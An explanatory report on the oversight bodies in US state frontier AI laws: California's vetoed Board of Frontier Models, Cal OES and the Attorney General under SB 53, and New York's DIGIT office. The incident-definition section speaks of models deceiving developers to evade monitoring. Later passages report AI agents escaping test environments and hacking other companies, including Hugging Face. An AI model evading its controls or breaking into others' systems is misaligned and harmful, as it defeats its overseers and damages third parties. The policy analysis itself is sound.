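# Oversight bodies in state frontier AI laws: California's Board of Frontier Models, the Office of Emergency Services and New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

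## What are these bodies, and which laws set them up or give them work?

A frontier AI law puts safety and disclosure duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. Each law needs government officials to read what the companies submit and government lawyers who can take a company to court.

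California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, gives oversight work to the state's Attorney General and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks, insurers and virtual currency firms. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

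### Which models and which companies

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model in almost the same words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, has a general range of outputs and can adapt to many distinct tasks. SB 1047 would have begun to regulate operators of computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of that size would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The 10^26 count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original training run, so a company can pass the threshold by training an existing model further.

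The threshold measures the effort that went into a model as a proxy for what the model can do. A developer can count that effort, but it is much harder to establish what the model can do.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and tell the state about serious incidents, but in both laws the clauses on civil penalties for breaking those duties name only large frontier developers.

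SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", regardless of the developer's revenue. A covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

### The three measures

SB 1047, the most demanding of the three, passed the California legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and bills, would have required a developer to do three things before training began: secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill would have barred a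 developer from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed annual statement of compliance and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The Board of Frontier Models, nine appointed members within the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps), would have had to approve the regulations and guidance that filled in the details.

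Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and the annual audit. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The company therefore largely writes its own safety rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from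 their in-house use of their own models. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. According to the governor's office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Cal OES receives incident reports, the Attorney General enforces the penalties, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year.

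New York became the second state with a law of this kind on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon rewrite it through a "chapter amendment", and the amended version of the RAISE Act is the one that will apply. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, S8828, brought the Act close to California's law. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

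S8828, in the New York State Senate's text, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, effective 1 January 2027. It requires much the same framework, transparency report and quarterly summaries as California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with the DFS office, which serves as a registration, and pay a share of the office's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office has a general power to write rules, which Cal OES lacks.

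Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Act, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency, will handle reports, registrations and fees. The Attorney General will also receive incident reports, and only the Attorney General can sue over violations of the main safety duties.

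### What a critical safety incident is

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same definition. Any one of these events counts:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
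3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share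 value does not count as property damage.

The bar for a critical safety incident is high, because three of the four events require actual harm and only the deception clause can apply to a near miss. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that in 2026 several developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. On a plain reading, a break-in like that is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, if the damage amounts to a catastrophic risk coming true, or if the model deceived its own developer in a way that meets that clause's other conditions. Developers may still report incidents that they aren't required to report.

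SB 1047 set a lower threshold. It defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Examples included the theft of a model's weights and a critical failure of the controls around the model.

### The jobs of an oversight body

Cal OES and DIGIT must each provide a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential channel for the summaries about in-house use.

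The statutes say little about how the offices should check the reports they receive. In both states the office "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public, but neither law explains what a review involves. An official could read a report and file it, or could spend weeks testing whether the company's account is accurate. SB 1047 would have given much of the checking to private auditors working under state regulations.

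An oversight body may also write rules. The legislature passes a statute that sets the main duties and authorizes an agency to supply the detail. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and adopts a final regulation, which binds companies much as the statute does. Courts can strike down a regulation that goes beyond the power the legislature granted. Guidance advises companies without binding them. DIGIT may adopt any rules needed to implement the RAISE Act. Under SB 53, Cal OES may adopt regulations only to name a federal standard that developers may follow in place of the state's own incident-reporting duty.

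Investigating means seeking facts that a company has not volunteered, by demanding documents or questioning staff. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly gives its reporting office the power to inspect a developer's premises or models, though DIGIT may consider rules that require more information after an incident. The attorneys general will probably do most of the investigating.

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies that break state law. Voters elect the attorney general in both California and New York. To penalize a developer under these laws, the attorney general must bring a civil action, and a court decides whether the company broke the law and how much it owes. Only California's Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation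 and $3 million for each later one. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can itself charge a large developer $1,000 for each day that a required disclosure statement is missing or false information in it goes uncorrected.

On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations and help enforce state laws on chatbots and intimate images.

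Finally, a body can advise the legislature. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but cannot change them itself. DIGIT's annual reports begin in January 2028 and may propose amendments to the RAISE Act. These reports will matter more to outsiders because both states exempt the underlying incident reports from their public-records laws.

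### New agency, new unit or new duty

A legislature can create a new agency, add a unit to an existing one, or give an existing agency another duty. A new agency can hire people who know the subject from the start, but it has to find leaders, staff and offices before it can do much. A new unit can rely on its parent agency's lawyers, accounts department and standing with industry. Adding a duty is quickest and cheapest, but the agency may put its older work first.

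The Board of Frontier Models would have been close to a new agency. The bill placed it within GovOps but made it independent of the Department of Technology and provided for its own executive officer. DIGIT is a new unit whose head answers to the superintendent of financial services, although, as Alston & Bird point out, its authority extends to large AI developers with no connection to finance. The statute calls it only "the office"; the longer name comes from a January 2026 proposal by Hochul, which Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) covered. Staffing it took time, even within an existing department. Spangler reported its first full-time hire, a deputy director, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the Act takes effect. SB 53 gives Cal OES a new duty but creates no AI unit or posts for AI specialists within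 it.

The table is current as of December 2026. The opening date of New York's registration portal comes from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| Measure | Body | Parent agency | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Board of Frontier Models | GovOps | Never created; bill vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Cal OES | Governor's office | Duties in force since 1 January 2026; first annual report due in January 2027 |
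| SB 53 (California) | Attorney General | None; elected office | Penalty powers in force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Department of Technology | GovOps | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | DIGIT | DFS | Registration open since 10 November 2026; Act in force from 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney General | None; elected office | ASSET unit announced; penalty powers start on 1 January 2027 |

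## What was the Board of Frontier Models meant to do?

In the version of SB 1047 that reached Governor Newsom, the Board of Frontier Models' only formal task was to approve or reject the regulations and guidance that GovOps would write every year. The board would not have received reports from AI companies, tested models or taken anyone to court.

For most of 2024, legislators had planned a larger body, a regulatory unit called the Frontier Model Division with about a dozen duties. They removed it two weeks before final passage. The division does not appear in the enrolled text, the official copy of what both houses passed (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), though summaries that rely on earlier drafts still describe it as part of the bill.

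### From a division to a board

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The California Legislature's record lists ten amended versions of the bill between that date and its enrolment on 3 September. The original version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* put the Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer projects.

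*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's 20 March version, lists the division's early duties. The division would review developers' annual certifications, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, issue safety standards, accredit outside auditors and publish anonymized incident reports. It would also run confidential forums where rival developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law.

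At that stage, the division's guidance would have been binding. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, and had to certify that finding to the division under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule them out, it had to put safeguards in place. Either way, it had to follow "covered guidance", which included the division's own publications, those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards body) and industry best practice. By July, developers only had to consider such guidance.

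The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the vote was on 21 May, when the bill still placed the division in the Department of Technology.

The board was the Assembly's idea. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took up the bill on 18 June and gave the division two more powers. From 2027 it could change the computing thresholds that define a covered model. It would also accredit auditors, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), acknowledges that a division with both powers could decide which companies the law reached and how strictly to hold them to it. The committee therefore put a five-member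 board above the division and moved the division from the Department of Technology to GovOps. It hoped that a mix of perspectives on the board would keep the division's work fair.

So the board began as a check on a state regulator and had no direct role in regulating companies. The design was unfinished, and Wiener promised the committee that he would keep working on the board's structure and responsibilities.

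The California Legislature's 3 July text of the bill kept the division "under the direct supervision" of the board. The division would no longer accredit auditors but would issue guidance on how to conduct an audit. On 15 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that removed the division and kept the board.

| Stage in 2024 | Oversight body | Parent body | Who receives developers' filings |
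|---|---|---|---|
| February to May | Frontier Model Division | Department of Technology | The division |
| June and July | Five-member board supervising the division | GovOps | The division |
| August, including the final bill | Nine-member board, no division | GovOps | Attorney General |

### The nine seats

The final text set out the membership as follows, starting on 1 January 2026.

| Who appoints | Seats | Required background | Senate confirmation |
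|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 1 | Member of the open-source community | Yes |
| Governor | 1 | Member of the AI industry | Yes |
| Governor | 1 | Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Governor | 1 | Expert in AI safety | Yes |
| Governor | 1 | Expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Speaker of the Assembly | 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | No |
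| Senate Rules Committee | 2 | None stated | No |

The open-source community means people who build and share AI models that anyone may download and modify. Its seat and the industry seat both date from June. The August amendments added seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, fields that match the catastrophes the bill addressed.

The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members. Members could have served for at most eight consecutive years, and each would have served "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them, so the governor could have dismissed a majority of the board at any time. The bill also required members to stay free of outside influence and take instructions from nobody, but the possibility of dismissal would have given them a reason to listen to whoever appointed them.

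A conflict-of-interest rule would have limited who could fill some seats. No member could have a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board", either on appointment or while serving. The phrase is odd because the board would only have approved rules that GovOps wrote. If it meant the companies those rules affected, the industry member could hardly have been a current employee or shareholder of a leading AI developer. More likely candidates were people from companies too small to train a covered model, or former employees who had sold their shares. An engineer at Meta, which releases its Llama models for others to build on, would probably have been ineligible for the open-source seat once Meta trained a covered model.

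The bill made the board "independent of the Department of Technology" without defining the phrase. The most natural reading is that the department's director, who is the state's chief information officer, could not have given the board orders or run its administration, even though both bodies would have been part of GovOps. The wording made sense because the Assembly had already taken the division away from the department.

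The bill did not make the board independent of GovOps or the governor. The governor could appoint an executive officer to run the board, subject to Senate confirmation, and remove that officer at will. The bill provided for no other staff. It also did not provide for a chair, a quorum or a voting rule, or specify whether members would be paid or work full-time.

### Who would have done what

Under the final text, the work would have run in this order:

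1. GovOps drafts the rules. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it issues regulations that update the computing thresholds, regulations that bind auditors, and guidance on preventing critical harms.
2. The board approves or refuses each of these. Nothing takes effect without its approval.
3. Developers file with the Attorney General. Besides incident reports and the annual statement of compliance, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign, they send redacted copies of the safety and security protocol and the audit report. The Attorney General can ask for the unredacted versions.
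4. Private auditors, whom the developers hire, carry out the annual audits.
5. The Attorney General decides whether to sue.

The board had a part only in the second step. If it had refused a draft, the bill's main duties would still have applied. The original threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until GovOps adopted a new one. Auditors would have followed their profession's best practices, as they would have had to for the first year anyway, because audits were to begin on 1 January 2026 and the first audit regulations were not due until a year later.

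The bill gave the Attorney General far more power. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, even if no harm had occurred.

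This arrangement separated the people who wrote the rules from the information they needed. Under the July text, the division would have read developers' certifications every year and used them to revisit its guidance every two years. The Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner could also have passed whistleblowers' complaints to the division. The final text let them give complaints to the governor or release them publicly, but did not mention GovOps or the board as recipients. It also gave neither body incident reports or a right to see them, although officials who had to rewrite safety guidance every year would want those reports most. GovOps and the board could have read the published protocols and audits, and nothing in the bill stopped the Attorney General from sharing more.

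### The dispute over the division

The most detailed case against the division came from Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models and one of the companies the bill would have regulated. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes, including eliminating the division.

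Anthropic gave three connected reasons. The division would have a "broad yet vague" mandate to define standards in a fast-moving field that had no settled best practices. Its staff would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models. And because the state could sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred, a mistaken standard could waste developers' effort or steer them towards measures that did not work. As an example, Anthropic said its own leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting a voluntary safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch.

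Anthropic proposed deterrence in place of state standards. Each developer would design and publish its own safety plan, and would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The state would step in before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or carry out its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this proposal the division would have no role, and GovOps would need only the power to raise the thresholds so that the law covered fewer models. Anthropic asked for the removal of the whole section that created the division. That section also created the board, which Anthropic's letter does not mention.

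The charge of vagueness has some support in the July text, which required the division to issue any guidance, standards and best practices "necessary to prevent unreasonable risks". Developers only had to consider this material, but they would have been wary of ignoring it, because the division's other duties could have given it weight in court. The division would also have advised the Attorney General on violations and drafted model jury instructions, including how those instructions should treat its own regulations.

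Anthropic also warned that the division might hurt startups. That was unlikely for companies training new models, because the law would apply only above $100 million in computing costs, a figure the division could not change. But for fine-tuned models, the July text set no minimum cost and let the division choose the computing threshold, so the division could in principle have extended the law to much smaller companies.

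The argument about inexperience is weaker than it looks. Almost everyone who had built frontier models worked for the companies to be regulated, so the objection would apply to any public regulator in this field. It applies to GovOps, a general administrative agency, at least as much as to a specialist unit that could have hired people with relevant expertise.

Trade associations opposed the bill on wider grounds. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of them, objected to "vague and impractical" requirements backed by harsh penalties. In the passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in June, the Chamber criticized the developers' duties and hardly mentioned the division. However, Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reported that many critics expected the division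 to lack the expertise for such a rapidly changing technology.

The committee's analysis defended the bill against its critics. It called the requirements "not onerous", pointed out that the bill created no licensing system, and described the division's discretion over the thresholds as tightly constrained. It also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. Wiener told the committee that the previous decade had shown what happens when new technologies grow unchecked. He later played down the division's importance, presenting its removal as a way to streamline the bill, since the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcement.

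The July text supports him on that last point, since it gave the division no power to sue, fine a developer or block a release. The underlying disagreement was over whether the state should set safety standards before anything had gone wrong. People who wanted such standards would want a body like the division to keep them up to date, but it would be of little use to those who preferred liability after harm had occurred.

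### What the August amendments conceded

Wiener said that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, gave the sponsors' account in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that the amendments removed the division because stakeholders feared "excessive institutional overhead", and moved its three most important responsibilities to GovOps. The table traces the main duties from the July text to the final one.

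| The division's duty in July | Who had it in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Update the computing thresholds | GovOps, with the board's approval |
| Issue safety guidance | GovOps, with the board's approval |
| Issue guidance on audits | GovOps, with the board's approval, now as binding regulations |
| Review developers' certifications and publish a summary | Nobody; the statements go to the Attorney General |
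| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Nobody |
| Publish anonymized incident reports | Nobody |
| Issue guidance on AI emergencies and appoint a committee to advise the governor on them | Nobody |
| Appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI | Nobody |
| Draft model jury instructions | Nobody; the bill itself lists factors for judging whether a developer took reasonable care |

The division's power to charge fees went too, and Pluribus News expected its abolition to make the bill cheaper.

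The three surviving duties were the ones that involved writing rules, and it is debatable whether they were the most important. The duties that disappeared were mostly about reading companies' submissions, telling the public about them and helping the state's lawyers understand them. Those jobs need technical staff, and after August no office had an explicit duty to provide any.

Other changes responded more directly to Anthropic. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill also replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. It set a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuned models to be covered, which, as Calvin noted, no agency could change. This minimum addressed the one part of the startup argument that had some substance.

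Legislators did not concede every point. GovOps could raise or lower the computing thresholds, although Anthropic had wanted it only to raise them. Legislators also made the audit provisions stricter, replacing guidance with regulations and moving the start date from 2028 to 2026.

In Anthropic's second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024), chief executive Dario Amodei placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. He wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He was still uneasy that some of the division's powers had gone to GovOps, which could now set binding rules for the auditors who would judge whether developers had taken reasonable care. He thought this could produce clear standards and a healthy auditing profession if done well, but could draw audits away from the core safety questions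 if done badly.

Removing the division won qualified approval from one important company, but few other critics changed their position. The division had never been most opponents' main objection. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed to be "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. Members of Congress who had already written to Newsom against the bill acknowledged the amendments in a letter of 19 August from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but still found substantial problems with the bill's structure. Three days later, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature, said that they duplicated federal work and asked for a veto.

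### How much power the board had left

The August amendments nearly doubled the board's size but removed most of its powers. Under the July version, the board would have supervised a working regulator that received every filing. Under the enrolled bill, it could only approve or reject regulations and guidance written by another agency. It could not propose rules, amend drafts, demand documents, open investigations or delay a model's release. Calvin described the board as overseeing GovOps's work under the bill, which overstates its role.

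The people with the most at stake do not seem to have worried about the board. Amodei's August letter discusses the remaining enforcement powers in some detail but never mentions the board, and neither does the U.S. Chamber's letter.

Approval is still a real power, and an agency that needs it will usually consult early and adjust its drafts. But the governor appoints the secretary who heads GovOps and would also have appointed five of the board's nine members. Assuming the board decided by simple majority, the legislature's four appointees could have stopped a rule only if at least one of the governor's joined them. A weapons scientist or an open-source developer might well have cared more about getting a rule right than about keeping the seat. The governor could have replaced a member who kept opposing GovOps's rules, though, so the board would have been a weak check on a governor determined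 to have a particular rule.

The board would probably have had the most influence over the audit regulations. Safety guidance was only advisory, and a refusal to change the thresholds would have left the existing ones in place. The audit rules would have bound every auditor of every covered developer, with civil penalties for auditors who broke them intentionally or recklessly. A board that included specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety could have kept sending back rules that allowed superficial audits until GovOps wrote stricter ones.

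## Why did California turn to its emergency office and Attorney General instead?

Newsom gave no sign that the Board of Frontier Models was among his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned the board once, as "a state entity" that would oversee the development of large models. He did not say whether California needed a new regulator or mention Cal OES.

Newsom's main complaint was about which models the bill covered. SB 1047 selected them by computing power and cost, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that large models would face strict standards even when they did basic things. He wanted a law to consider whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He asked for an "empirical trajectory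 analysis" of AI systems, which seems to mean evidence about how their abilities are developing.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers needed safety protocols, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He also wrote that consequences for bad actors had to be "clear and enforceable". SB 1047 had already assigned enforcement to the Attorney General.

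### How Cal OES came into the bill

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, made up largely of academics. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report outlined an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify", in which companies manage the risks of their own models and disclose their evidence, and the government checks what they disclose.

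The group also considered adverse event reporting, which collects reports of harm from products already in use. Drug regulators have relied on it for decades. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group expected difficulty in defining an adverse event clearly and in giving the government enough resources to monitor the reports. Whether the resources are enough depends a good deal on which office receives the reports.

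Legislators drew on the group's work when they wrote SB 53 but did not follow all of it. The group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's own characteristics, such as headcount, because they might miss important companies. It thought training compute might be the most attractive measure. SB 53 uses training compute to define a frontier model, but adds a test based on the developer's revenue for the heavier duties. A year after Newsom criticized a bill for targeting only the largest and most expensive models, he signed one that also starts with the largest models, though it requires much less of developers.

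Legislators added Cal OES to the bill late. In July 2025, when the California State Assembly's privacy committee described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach", the bill assigned the yearly summary of incidents to the Attorney General. It also gave the Attorney General the power to write regulations, which legislators later removed. Under the Assembly's amendments of 5 September, developers report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis for the Senate. Newsom signed the bill 24 days after those amendments. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee mistakenly called the agency the "Office of Emergency Management".

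Neither the veto message nor the statute gives a reason for choosing Cal OES. Two of the sixteen legislative findings that open SB 53 come close. Both describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after its release, and the later one says timely reports keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". These findings support telling the government quickly, but they don't explain why the reports should go to Cal OES rather than the Attorney General or the Department of Technology.

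Several reasons seem likely, though they are inferences. Cal OES already existed, and it ran a unit that dealt with cyberattacks and handled businesses' confidential information. It is also part of the governor's office, so a serious report could reach the governor quickly. Companies might also speak more freely to an office that cannot fine them. This last reason is the weakest, because the law allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", a phrase that does not exclude the Attorney General.

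### Who does what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides the work among four bodies, each with a report due around the start of 2027.

| Body | Task | Report | Date | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receive incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | Anonymized, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed | Every year, beginning 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor |
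| Attorney General | Sue for civil penalties; receive whistleblowers' reports | Anonymized, combined information on whistleblowers' reports | Every year, beginning 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor |
| Department of Technology | Review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | Recommendations on whether and how to change them | By 1 January 2027, then every year | Legislature |
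| Consortium within GovOps | Plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster | A framework for building and running it | Once, by 1 January 2027 | Legislature |

Cal OES receives the most information. Its form for reporting critical safety incidents must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. The office must restrict the internal-use risk summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. It may not be the first to hear of an emergency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police, within 24 hours, but it still has 15 days to report to Cal OES.

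The Attorney General's role under the law depends on reports from employees as well as documents. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The law does not list Cal OES among the recipients of these protected reports.

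A company therefore reports an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, while its safety staff are steered towards the Attorney General. Either account might show that the other is incomplete. The law lets both offices pass reports to other agencies but doesn't require them to compare what they receive. Whether they do will depend on a working arrangement between the Attorney General, who is elected, and the Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor.

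The Department of Technology's review partly meets Newsom's demand for a law that could keep pace with the technology. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, advice from academics, industry and open-source developers, and how simple each definition is to apply. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this, since they usually cannot count the operations in a company's training run. The department accepted comments through an online form until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The page directs anyone who wants to report an incident to Cal OES.

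The only appointed panel of experts in SB 53 is the CalCompute consortium, which has little to do with oversight. It must plan a state-owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, with staff to run it and help people use it. It is also meant to estimate the cost and suggest who should pay. Its 14 unpaid members include academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts, and the secretary of GovOps appoints eight of them. The scheme takes effect only if the Legislature funds it, and the consortium dissolves once it has submitted its report. California's register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the report's deadline but no filing.

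### What Cal OES has built

Cal OES describes itself as California's lead homeland security agency. It deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and also with cyberattacks through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the unit that took on its duties under SB 53.

Public.Law's *Government Code section 8586.5* requires Cal OES to lead the center and makes the center the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. The center also includes the Department of Technology, the state's military department and the California Highway Patrol, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities*. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a team that responds to cyber incidents, publishes alerts about new threats, and helps police with criminal investigations. The center's analysts study phishing emails for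 clues about the attackers and share those clues with partner agencies.

For SB 53, the center has a secure online portal and a short web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers use the portal to report critical safety incidents and submit their internal-use risk summaries, and members of the public can also use it to report incidents. Cal OES has therefore provided the two channels that the statute required.

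The page gives almost no guidance. Most of the background text comes straight from the law's opening findings, and the rest quotes the clause on quarterly summaries and links to the full bill. Developers can't learn from it how much detail a summary needs, or how to decide whether a model's deception has "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Large companies have lawyers for such questions, but an ordinary person who wants to report an incident has to explain why it qualifies with only the link to the statute for help.

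Cal-CSIC is better suited to some of what the law covers than to the rest. Stolen model weights are a familiar kind of problem for a cybersecurity team, and a cyberattack that an AI agent carries out by itself is partly familiar too. A model that deceives its own developers or helps someone make a biological weapon is further from the center's usual work.

### Is a mailbox enough?

SB 53 can look like a reporting system without a regulator. After Cal OES reviews incident reports, the law clearly requires it only to publish a yearly summary. Cal OES cannot set safety standards, order a company to fix a fault or impose a fine. The Attorney General can sue, but doesn't automatically see the incident reports. The day after the signing, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry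 and had lost provisions on safety and liability.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The working group had anticipated this kind of problem when it warned that adverse events would be hard to define.

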